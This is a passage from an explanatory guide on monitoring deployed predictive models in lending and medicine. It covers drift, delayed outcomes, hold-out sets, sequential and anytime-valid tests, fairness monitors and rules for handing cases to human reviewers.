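Data drift does not always cause harm. If the lender advertises to nurses, it will receive more applications from people with steady incomes. The index may then pass 0.25 even though the model scores every one of those applications correctly.

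Harm can also occur without data drift. Suppose a regulator discovers that one of the clinic's approved medicines is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. The same patients ask for the same tablets, so the index stays near zero, but some renewals that seemed safe in March are unsafe in April. The definition of an outcome can change too. After international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, models trained on the old one performed erratically against the new standard, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

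An alarm about inputs also doesn't show what caused the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit checks as a sign of high risk. A new company enters the market and runs a check on everyone for its own marketing. Every customer's file now contains an extra check, so many customers look riskier although nobody's finances have changed. A lender that mistook this drift for a real decline in applicants' creditworthiness might tighten its threshold when it should correct the variable.

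### Defaults that take months to appear

Du Pisanie and colleagues say default is usually defined as three missed payments within 12 months. A lender that approves 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% expects five defaults, but it can't fully compare that prediction with the outcomes until a year has passed. By then the invented lender has decided another 120,000 applications.

A lender can shorten the wait for loan outcomes by tracking early repayment signals, such as a missed first payment or a failed direct debit. Suppose 2% of its borrowers normally miss the first payment. If 4% of March's borrowers miss it, the lender has a warning by May. These signals are less accurate than the final outcomes, because some people miss a payment after mistyping an account number, while others pay for eight months and then lose their jobs.

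Another remedy is to estimate the model's performance from its own predicted probabilities, without waiting for outcomes. If those probabilities are correct, 1,000 approved loans with an average predicted default risk of 4% should produce 40 defaults, and the lender can calculate expected error rates in the same way. This takes little extra work and accounts for changes in the mix of applicants, but it assumes that the probabilities are still correct. If a recession doubled every borrower's risk, the method would still predict 40 defaults instead of 80.

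Covid produced both kinds of drift at once. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (around 35%) said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. The likely causes included rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers reduce or pause payments. Forbearance can also make missed payments unavailable as an early signal, since a borrower on a payment holiday has no payment due.

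The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that one-time testing was not enough and that banks needed more continuous monitoring, although the survey recorded the banks' own impressions and did not measure how much accuracy their models lost.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. Its repayment records therefore cover only people whom the model scored as low risk, which makes the model look better than it is. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), records of accepted applicants implied that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the figure was about 21% when the model chose from a representative group of new applicants.

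The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications, including some it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

Refused applicants cannot account for the whole gap. Monedo accepted about 69% of its other applications. If the random sample had the same mix, its bad rate could not have exceeded 58% even if everyone Monedo would have refused had defaulted. The sample probably differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period.

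Suppose the invented lender would normally refuse 3,500 applications a month but approves 2% of them at random, making 70 extra loans, and a quarter of those default. If it gains $400 on each good loan and loses $3,600 on each bad one, it loses an average of $600 a loan, or $42,000 a month. After a year it has 840 such loans and can estimate the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse to within about three percentage points, or about seven points for one of six age groups of equal size. Limiting the experiment to applicants just above the 10% threshold would cost far less, but the lender would learn nothing about those with scores of 40%.

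Kozodoi and colleagues also developed a way to estimate a model's accuracy without refused applicants' outcomes. It starts from a prior estimate of each refused applicant's chance of default, which can come from the current model. The method uses these chances to randomly assign each refused applicant an outcome, calculates the model's accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together, then repeats this many times and averages the results.

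On Monedo's data, the method's typical error in estimating the model's ranking accuracy was 0.01, compared with 0.12 when the researchers ignored refused applicants. In their simulations, the method gave better estimates than ignoring these applicants did, even when the prior estimates were poor. It became less accurate when staff overrode the model for reasons missing from the model's data, such as a court judgment over a debt. The researchers could test their estimates on real loans only because Monedo had approved some at random, so the method does not replace that kind of experiment.

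Random approval raises an ethical problem because it can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Of the lender's 70 extra borrowers each month, about 52 get a loan they can repay and would otherwise have been refused. The other 18 or so end up with a default on their records. They asked for the money, but many people take an approval as a sign that the lender has checked they can afford the debt, and these borrowers were approved at random.

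The lender can reduce the harm by making these loans small, excluding applicants with the highest risk scores, and waiving late fees. Telling applicants about the lottery would respect their choice, but some would decline, making the sample less representative. With those protections the experiment seems defensible, since it also helps future applicants whom the model would wrongly refuse.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

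In medicine, a correct warning can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, so the warning later looks like a false alarm. In an invented example, a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, which cuts each treated patient's risk from 40% to 10%.

| | If nobody acted on the warnings | After doctors act |
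|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that prove correct | 40% | 16% |
| Share of deteriorations the model flagged | 40/50 = 80% | 16/26 = 62% |

The model is as accurate as before, and 24 patients are better off, but both measures have fallen. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found a similar effect in simulations. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct warnings differed from its true value by about 65%, and the apparent share of events flagged differed by about 40%. A hospital that relied on such figures might abandon a model that was working.

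Retraining the model on the new records could be worse. The records would show that patients of this kind seldom deteriorate, so the new version would give them lower scores. Doctors who relied on those scores might then stop treating the patients who most need it.

Predictions can also cause the events they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that charges a supposedly risky borrower a higher rate, which pushes the borrower into default, and a hospital that withdraws life-saving treatment because a model predicts death. In both cases the outcome makes the model look accurate. A monitor that tracks only accuracy could therefore pass a harmful model and flag a helpful one.

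One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a randomly chosen group of patients, often called a hold-out set, and observe their outcomes under ordinary care. The invented hospital would have to withhold about 92 warnings to measure the share of correct warnings to within ten percentage points. Each warning prevents 0.24 deteriorations on average, so about 22 more patients would deteriorate.

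The cost per person is smaller in large populations. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, prove that total costs can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the total cost.

Whether withholding a risk score is acceptable depends on what the score warns of. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two models. Scotland's SPARRA model gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the coming year. The researchers think a hospital system could make a case for withholding this score, because doctors have many other sources of information and any harm is likely to be small and slow. They reject withholding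 scores from the Epic sepsis model, which warns of an immediate threat to life in patients who may be too ill to consent.

Even in the milder case, asking for consent is a problem because people who volunteer differ from those who do not. A hold-out set of volunteers would be biased and might make the model less accurate for everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random treats neighbors alike, but care then depends on where a patient lives. Chislett and colleagues point out that refusing to withhold scores is also risky, because an inaccurate model can harm patients across the whole population. The choice is hardest for the most important warnings, where a missing score and a wrong one are both dangerous.

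Approving a loan at random gives an applicant an option they would otherwise have been refused. Withholding a warning is harder to justify because it denies a patient a protection that others receive. To measure accuracy, the hospital also has to calculate the score and keep it from the doctor, so if the patient then deteriorates, the hospital will have a record of a warning it chose not to pass on.

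Causal adjustment avoids this by estimating what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many more patients received treatment because of the model and how much the treatment lowered their risk. In the invented hospital, suppose that doctors would have treated none of the 80 patients if the model had not warned them, and that treatment lowered each patient's risk by 30 percentage points. Treatment then prevented 24 events. Adding those to the 16 observed events gives the true figure of 40 correct warnings in 100.

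The result depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital believed that treatment cut risk by 40 points, it would count 32 prevented events and put the share of correct warnings at 48%. The hospital also has to assume that no unrecorded factor, such as a doctor's impression of how ill someone looks, affects both who gets treatment and who deteriorates. Data from ordinary practice cannot confirm that assumption. The method so far covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay.

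*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to compare several ways of monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days. Clinicians could respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored this response was the fastest to detect a fault that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other settings.

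Randomizing the appointments sped up detection only when the fault affected patients who received one, the less common choice, and slowed it when the fault affected patients who did not. A hospital should therefore simulate its own case before accepting the ethical drawbacks of an experiment. The method that worked most consistently, which looked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients, performed about as well on ordinary records as on randomized ones.

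Adjustment becomes harder as doctors trust the model more. If they treat every flagged patient, no untreated patients with similar scores remain for comparison. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) found in other simulations that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

### What hospitals check

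Karandeep Singh, the chief AI officer at UC San Diego Health, says in *Responsible AI in Health Care* (Lugo, 2025) that predictive tools trained at one health system often work poorly elsewhere. It is therefore important to evaluate a model at each hospital that uses it.

Among US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. The figures come from a University of Minnesota study, published in January 2025, that analyzed 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals. Local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, even though hospitals that buy a model developed elsewhere have more reason to test it.

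The federal survey for 2024 gives higher figures. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after installation. Much of the difference is probably because these figures include hospitals that evaluated only some of their models. In the 2023 survey, 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to the Minnesota figures. By 2024 those shares had risen to 71% and 57%, which suggests real progress.

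Even so, only 58% of the hospitals had followed up all or most of their models after installation. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from continuous monitoring to a single check. A single check may come too early to catch a decline. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a study that followed four models for two and a half years, across 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually, and the decline was most noticeable at one year.

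### Language models

Language models, which write text such as visit summaries and replies to patients, are harder to monitor with these methods because their output usually has no risk score to sort into bands, and often no later event proves it right or wrong. Of 2,174 US hospitals surveyed in 2024, 31.5% already used language models within their electronic records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. AHRQ warns that AI tools can produce plausible but clinically inappropriate output that existing safety systems may not catch. It recommends asking vendors about updates and rates of invented content before buying a tool, and comparing the tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures.

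Hospitals can get a useful early signal by tracking how often clinicians rewrite drafts and what they change. A second program can also check every text, as in Utah's renewal trial, but it may miss the same errors as the first. The clinic's random rechecks would also work for text. At three minutes each, checking 200 texts a week would take a doctor ten hours.

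## Deciding when a warning is real

Every week a doctor at the clinic rechecks a random 200 automated renewals, and the medical director steps in if the doctor would have refused more than four. Suppose the software is working well and doctors would refuse only 1% of its renewals. By chance, a sample of 200 will still contain five or more of these in about 5% of weeks. Over 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

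1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test, repeated for long enough, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. Clinical trials have the same problem when a data monitoring committee looks at interim results. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They set a test's error rate at 10%, and the test kept to that rate when they ran it once on each dataset, but when they recalculated it as new data arrived, the share of datasets with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

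The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 52 tests, leaving about 0.1% for each. The clinic would then have to wait for nine disputed renewals in one week. If the true rate rose to 4%, twice the clinic's limit, 59% of weeks would still fall short of nine. Because the correction treats each week separately, it would also miss seven disputed renewals in each of four successive weeks, which would be strong evidence of a fault.

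### Adding up the evidence

Better methods accumulate evidence from one decision to the next. Suppose the lender also offers car loans. In testing, its car loan model approved 60% of applicants in the age group with the highest approval rate and 54% of those under 25, a selection ratio of 0.90. A faulty update then cuts the approval rate for applicants under 25 to 45%, which lowers the ratio to 0.75.

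Each decision about a young applicant is slightly more likely under one of these two rates than under the other. A refusal has a probability of 55% if the rate has fallen and 46% if it has not, so it is 0.55/0.46, or 1.196, times as likely after a fall. This figure is the likelihood ratio. For an approval it is 0.45/0.54, or 0.833. The monitor adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each refusal adds 0.179 to a running total and each approval subtracts 0.182. While the true rate is 54%, the total drifts downward. After the fall it rises, on average, by

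0.55 × 0.1787 − 0.45 × 0.1823 = 0.0162 per decision

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test of this kind in 1945. It has an upper limit, at which the tester concludes that the rate has fallen, and a lower limit, at which the tester concludes that it has not and stops testing. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall, the limits are about 4.5 and −2.3.

A model that was fine in March can fail later, so the lender has to keep monitoring it and drops the lower limit. It sets the upper limit at ln(100), or 4.6. As long as the true approval rate is 54% or higher, the chance that the total ever reaches 4.6 is at most 1%. If the fall has already happened when monitoring begins, the alarm comes after an average of about 284 decisions (4.6/0.0162).

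The method has a weakness when the fault comes later. After 1,000 healthy decisions the total will have sunk to about −16, and a fall that starts then will take nearly 1,300 decisions to detect. The cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page of Cambridge introduced in 1954, solves this by resetting any negative total to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + latest log likelihood ratio)

With the same limit of 4.6, this chart would detect the fall after about 235 decisions on average, even if the fall began after years of healthy operation. But the chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, in this example about once every 7,000 decisions, or every 35 weeks if the lender receives 200 applications a week from young people.

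### Betting against the model

A newer family of methods, called anytime-valid tests, keeps the lifetime guarantee and needs fewer assumptions about what has gone wrong. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain them as gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each decision. The payoffs must be fair, which means that the gambler cannot expect to gain while the system is within its limits. After each decision,

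new wealth = old wealth × payoff

A record of wealth built this way is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding $100. To keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, the monitor raises its alarm at $100. In general, the threshold is $1/α for a chance of at most α.

For the car loans, the gambler's payoffs can be the two likelihood ratios, 1.196 for a refusal and 0.833 for an approval. These average 1 when the approval rate is 54%, and at any higher rate the gambler loses money on average. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth equals the running total in Wald's method, so betting and Wald's method give the same alarm here.

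| Method | Update after each decision | Alarm | Guarantee while nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, upper limit only | Add the log likelihood ratio | Total reaches ln(1/α) | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Add it, then reset a negative total to zero | Total reaches the limit | A minimum average time to a false alarm |
| E-process | Multiply wealth by a fair payoff | Wealth reaches 1/α | Chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α |

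In the betting version, the gambler can change the bet before any decision or divide the stake among several bets. This helps because a bet on one size of fall may be useless against another. If the approval rate drops to 50% instead of 45%, refusals and approvals are equally common. One of each multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.196 × 0.833, or 0.996, so the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that evidence can stall in the same way when a model drifts in an unexpected direction.

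Betting half the money on a fall to 45% and half on a fall to 50% solves this. It delays detection of the larger fall by at most about 43 decisions on average. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a mixture of this general kind gathers evidence at least as fast as the best single bet in the family it draws on. In their experiments on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, mixtures also detected faults sooner than existing monitors.

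An e-process that starts on the first day has the same trouble with late faults as Wald's test. *E-detectors* (2022) gives a general remedy, which is to combine e-processes started at different times. In the simplest version, a gambler whose wealth falls below $1 goes back to $1, which reproduces the cumulative-sum chart. As Podkopaev and Ramdas note, restarting tests in this way weakens the guarantee to an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/α. With an alarm at $100, the guaranteed average is only 100 decisions. The true average for the car loans is about 7,000, so a lender should estimate its own average by simulation.

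### Small groups wait longest

The detection time depends on the number of decisions, and a small group takes longer to supply them.

| Approval rate falls from 54% to | Average decisions before the alarm | At 200 decisions a week | At 20 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 284 | Under 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 50% | 1,434 | 7 weeks | 72 weeks |

The second row assumes that the gambler bet on the right size of fall. Both rows show averages for falls present from the start, and about 8% of the larger falls would take more than twice as long as the average to detect.

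On average, the lender has refused about 26 more young people than it should have by the time the alarm for the larger fall goes off, whether the group is large or small. The harm lasts ten days in the large group but more than three months in the small one, where it affects everyone who applies during that time. A better statistical method can shorten that period only slightly, because the small group's 20 decisions a week provide little information.

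### Tests on deployed models

A monitor of approval rates can raise an alarm about a harmless change. If a recession makes the lender more cautious with everyone, the approval rate for young people falls but the selection ratio may not. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to track a model's errors directly so that harmless changes don't trigger an alarm.

Suppose a model made errors in 10% of 1,000 test cases, so its true error rate is probably no higher than 12.5%. The organization tolerates an increase of five percentage points, which sets the alarm threshold at 17.5%. As outcomes arrive, the monitor recalculates the lowest error rate consistent with them and raises an alarm if that rate exceeds the threshold. The calculation adjusts for the repeated checks.

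One experiment tested a model on distorted images of handwritten digits, and only one of the distortions consistently harmed its performance enough to cross the limit. The test requires true outcomes, so the clinic could use it on its doctors' rechecks, but the lender would have to wait months to see which borrowers default.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied anytime-valid tests to real US mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans. The models predicted which borrowers would pay off their loans early, for example by refinancing. When interest rates fall, far more borrowers pay early, and the predictions are too low even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu separated errors in ranking from errors in the total by taking the month's total as given. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers pay early, the test depends only on whether those 300 had high scores.

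For a model retrained every year, Xu estimated that 78% of the variance in monthly ranking accuracy between 2004 and 2015 was noise that would have appeared even if the relationship between scores and early repayment had never changed. The uncertainty is wide, from 57% to 100%, but a bank team that investigated every monthly dip would have wasted much of its time.

Xu then ran the tests on data from 2016 to 2025. The monitor for the overall level crossed its limit in January 2018. A test for serious weakening of the relationship, with at most a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm, never raised an alarm. In April 2018, a more sensitive rule, which averages at least 20 months to a false alarm, detected a decline in a model that nobody had retrained since 2015. These results are compatible because a relationship can weaken without passing the tolerance. The bank can correct the level by adjusting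 the predictions, but a weaker relationship calls for a review of the model.

The guarantees hold only if the data meet the test's assumptions. The car loan calculation, for example, assumes that decisions are independent. If a broker sends 30 weak applications from young people on the same day and the model rightly refuses them all, the total rises by 5.4, which is enough to trigger an alarm even if it started at zero. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a severe case in which e-detectors monitoring real streams of forecasts raised alarms in all 135 runs at every limit tested. It recommends running the monitor on data known to be healthy and publishing the number of alarms alongside any theoretical guarantee.

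Ordinary tests can also raise false alarms or miss real changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. On two datasets without drift, a standard test on a rolling window of recent results raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of cases, compared with 3% for an e-process. A calibrated method related to the cumulative-sum chart kept false alarms low but found one subtle change in only 8% of cases on the first dataset and 40% on the second. The e-process found the same change in 97% and 83% of cases.

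### Monitors that estimate unfairness

Some monitors estimate the size of a gap between groups instead of only raising an alarm. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built programs that update such an estimate after every decision, along with a margin of error. For approval rates, the monitor pairs the first decision in one group with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. It subtracts one result from the other in each pair and averages the differences. After t pairs, the margin at 95% confidence is

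√(2 × ln(40) / t)

An estimate accurate to within five percentage points therefore takes about 2,950 pairs. This margin is deliberately cautious, but a group with 20 decisions a week would wait almost three years for the estimate.

The formula also applies only to a single check. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a monitor which is 95% reliable at each check will almost surely be wrong at some point. Henzinger and colleagues offer a wider margin that holds for all checks at once, but they used the single-check version in their experiments.

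Their method assumes that the system's probabilities stay fixed while the monitor runs, and that each step depends only on the current state. They tested it on a simulated bank, not real loans. When the monitor had access to every relevant step, each update took about 13 to 22 microseconds and the estimates centered on the true values. When part of the process was hidden, the monitor needed about four billion observations to reduce the margin to 0.1 for the simplest measure, and about a trillion for the gap in approval rates. The simulated bank would take thousands of years to collect even four billion. Much of the problem came from a very cautious assumption about how long the bank takes to reach a stable pattern.

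A lender's decisions can also change the people it decides about, because an approved borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for the resulting gap in average scores between two groups. In the paper's model, each repayment or default changes the score by one point. The monitor subtracts these known changes from past observations, estimates the original average, and adds the changes back.

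In simulations, the estimates followed the true gap. They showed that a bank that maximized its returns became fairer over time, by this measure, than one that gave creditworthy applicants in both groups equal chances of a loan. The result depends on three assumptions that real lending violates: the monitor knows exactly how each outcome changes a score, applicants are a random sample of their group, and repayment is visible at once.

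No monitor can guarantee future fairness without some assumption about how the system may change. A lender's model could treat two groups equally for a million decisions and then treat them unequally on the next one.

*Fairness Shields* (2024) describes software that corrects a gap between groups directly, by reversing some decisions so that the gap is within a limit at the end of each period. Without it, models exceeded the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases on German credit records and three other datasets. Some of those cases were due to chance, because each period had only 100 decisions. A fair lender that approves half of its applicants and sees 50 from each group will show a gap of more than ten percentage points about 27% of the time.

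*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a gentler version that reverses decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the gap. It reversed about 25 of every 500 decisions and left an average gap of 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 and 7.2 for two earlier shields. The paper also allows a starting period before the program must keep the gap within its limit, because early rates mean little. After four applicants, for example, no approval rate between 60% and 70% is possible.

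These programs may suit advertising, where reversing a decision does a person little harm. In lending, they could reject a reliable borrower because of how earlier applicants in the same group fared. A clinic would struggle to justify denying a patient a safe prescription renewal to balance an average.

### Setting the limit from the costs

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common faults are as well as on the false-alarm rate, so a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1% doesn't make an alarm 99% likely to be real. If the lender thinks there is a 2% chance that its latest update was faulty, the odds against a fault are 49 to 1. Evidence that is 100 times as likely with a fault as without one changes the odds to 100 to 49 in favor of a fault, or a 67% probability.

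Whether 67% is enough to suspend the model depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the initial chance of a fault, and W is the gambler's wealth, suspending is the cheaper choice when

W > (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed harm) × (1 − p)/p

If a needless suspension of the car loan model would cost $30,000 in staff time and lost business, and a real fault left until the next monthly review would cost $60,000, the limit is 0.5 × 49, or about 25. The average detection time drops from 284 decisions to 197. For a clinic where a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the limit is about 5. An update known to be risky also justifies a lower limit. If the lender puts the chance of a fault at 10%, its limit falls from 25 to 4.5.

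This comparison leaves out a third option, waiting another day for more data. Its inputs are also guesses, while the 1% guarantee requires no estimate of how common faults are. The formula is most useful for identifying a limit that is far too high or too low.

A lender's incentives can also distort the limit, because the lender pays for a needless stop while wrongly refused applicants bear much of the cost of a missed harm. If the lender counts only its own $6,000 share of the $60,000, its limit rises from 25 to 245.

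### Many monitors and alarm fatigue

A real lender with six age groups and four loan products would have 24 approval rates to monitor. Testing each rate weekly at the 5% level would produce about 62 false alarms a year. If the models develop two real faults a year, and each triggers one alarm, only about one alarm in 32 would be real. If each investigation takes half a day, staff would spend 31 working days a year on false alarms.

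People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or dismiss alarms without looking. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can make an additional monitor harmful, because the monitor's false alarms lead people to give real ones less attention.

Limiting each e-process's lifetime chance of a false alarm helps, but these chances add up. If each of 24 e-processes has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 24%. To keep the total at 1%, the lender can require each e-process to reach a wealth of $2,400, instead of $100, before it raises an alarm. Detecting the fall from 54% to 45% then takes an average of 479 decisions, or about 24 weeks for the group with 20 applications a week.

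An equal division puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose only one of the 24 groups is that small and the others have 200 decisions a week. The lender could give the small group half of the 1% and divide the rest among the other 23. Detection would then take 16 weeks instead of 24 in the small group, and little more than a day longer in the others.

The lender can also average the wealth of all 24 gamblers and raise an alarm when the average reaches $100. This detects a fault sooner when it affects many groups, because the average combines their evidence. It also means that a broken income feed produces one alarm instead of 24, though the lender still has to look at the separate figures to find the cause.

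### An early warning and a stronger limit

A single limit has to be low enough to catch harm early and high enough to justify a suspension. Two limits can serve these purposes separately, as they do at the clinic, with the lower one for early detection and the higher one for suspension.

| True rate of disputed renewals | More than 4 in 200: review | More than 8 in 200: suspension |
|---|---|---|
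| 1% (healthy) | About 2.7 false alarms a year | One false alarm in about 90 years |
| 4% (twice the limit) | 90% chance of an alarm each week | 41% chance of an alarm each week |

A review takes the medical director an hour or two, so two or three needless ones a year are tolerable. A needless suspension every 90 years is too rare to matter. If the true rate rises to 4%, the director will probably know within a week, while reaching the suspension limit takes about two and a half weeks on average.

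The lender can use the same e-process for both stages. It could investigate when the gambler's wealth reaches $10, which takes an average of 142 decisions, and suspend the model at $100, which takes an average of 284. If nothing is wrong, there is up to a 10% chance that the early warning will ever go off. The warning gives investigators time to read refused applications and check the data feeds before the suspension. They would have about five days in a group with 200 decisions a week, and about seven weeks in a group with 20.

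The response to each stage needs to be chosen as carefully as the limit. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and the paper concludes that existing methods lack a response that does only limited harm when an alarm is wrong. An investigation comes close to being such a response, because the model keeps running and applicants notice nothing.

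When a group is small, the lender can respond more strongly at the first stage. With 20 applications a week and an approval rate of 45%, the model refuses about 11 people a week. A loan officer could review every refusal from the first warning onward, so those applicants would not have to wait another seven weeks until there is enough data to tell whether the warning is real.

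## Passing single cases to a person

Software usually passes a case to a person because something in that one application or patient record makes its answer doubtful. Less often, the cause is a warning about a whole group, as when a loan officer reviews every refusal in a small age group. Some rules for passing on single cases use fixed triggers. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of clinical trial software that processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own, but passes a report to a person if the coding is inconsistent or the event may be serious. Other rules calculate how doubtful each case is.

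### Confidence thresholds and Chow's rule

The simplest calculated rule uses only the model's score. The organization picks a threshold, say 90%, and passes a case to a person if the probability of the likelier answer is below it. A loan applicant with a 5% risk of default has a 95% chance of repaying, so the software approves the loan. At a 30% risk, the chance of repayment is only 70%, so a loan officer decides. This rule guarantees nothing by itself, and the choice of 90% may be arbitrary.

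In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed how to choose the threshold. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a handover as a loss of d. If the more likely answer has probability m, an automatic decision has an average loss of 1 − m, so a handover is better when m is below 1 − d. A 90% threshold is therefore right if a handover is a tenth as bad as an error. When the model's probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors with the same number of handovers.

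For loans, Chow's rule has to allow for errors with unequal costs. Suppose the invented lender also makes larger loans, on which approving a defaulter costs $5,000 and refusing a good payer costs $1,000 in lost profit. A review costs $250 and halves the expected loss. If p is the risk of default, the expected cost in dollars is 5,000p for approving, 1,000(1 − p) for refusing, and 250 plus half the smaller of those two amounts for a review.

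| Default risk | Approve | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $950 | $375 | Approve |
| 12% | $600 | $880 | $550 | Review |
| 30% | $1,500 | $700 | $600 | Review |
| 45% | $2,250 | $550 | $525 | Review |
| 60% | $3,000 | $400 | $450 | Refuse |

A review pays for itself only when the better automatic decision would lose more than $500 on average. Approving loses $500 at a 10% risk and refusing loses $500 at a 50% risk, so the lender should send cases between 10% and 50% to a person. Under the plain 90% threshold, the lender would have sent everyone between 10% and 90%, including applicants above 50% whom it would be cheaper to refuse without a review.

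This result depends heavily on how much reviewers reduce losses. The better automatic decision loses at most $833 on average, at a risk of one in six. If a review cut losses by less than 30%, it would save less than $250 on every applicant, and the lender should not send anyone to a reviewer. The result also depends on accurate scores. If the real risks were twice the scores, an applicant with a score of 8% should go to a reviewer, but the software would approve the loan.

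### When reviewers can take only half the cases

Suppose 2,000 applications a month are spread evenly between 10% and 50%, and the loan officers have time to review 1,000. Reviewing all 2,000 would save about $167,000 a month after paying for the reviews. If the officers take cases in order of arrival until their time runs out, they save half of that, about $83,000.

Reviewers do better by taking the cases between 13.3% and 33.3%, where a review saves most. This saves $125,000, or three-quarters of the full amount, with half the staff time. In a busy month, the lender can find the same cutoffs by calculating as if a review cost $333 instead of $250.

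The software refuses most of the applicants who lose their review. It automatically approves about 167 people with risks just above 10% and refuses another 833 with risks between 33.3% and 50%, although about 486 of those refused would have repaid. In a quieter month a loan officer would have looked at their files. Reviewing these 1,000 cases as well would save the lender another $42,000 a month after costs, so hiring more staff would be worthwhile here even before counting the applicants' interests.

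### Conformal prediction sets

Chow's rule fails when the probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, avoids that problem by using the scores only to rank cases. It produces a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single answer. If the set contains more than one outcome, or none, a person decides.

The lender can build the sets from loans whose outcomes it knows:

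1. It takes 199 borrowers who defaulted and sorts their scores from highest to lowest. The 180th score is, say, 8%. From now on, "default" is in the set of any applicant with a score of 8% or more.
2. It takes 1,999 borrowers who repaid and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The 1,800th score is, say, 35%. "Repay" is in the set of any applicant with a score of 35% or less.
3. Applicants below 8% have only "repay" in their set, and the software approves them. Applicants above 35% have only "default", and the software refuses them. Everyone else has both and goes to a loan officer.

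A new defaulter is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with the 199 old ones, so the chance of placing in the top 180 is 90%. On average, the software therefore approves no more than 10% of future defaulters and refuses no more than 10% of future good payers. This is true even if every score is twice as high as it should be, because doubling the scores does not change the ranking.

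The guarantee holds only if new applicants resemble the old ones, so drift breaks it. The lender also needs outcomes for the kind of people it normally refuses, which it can get only by approving some of them at random.

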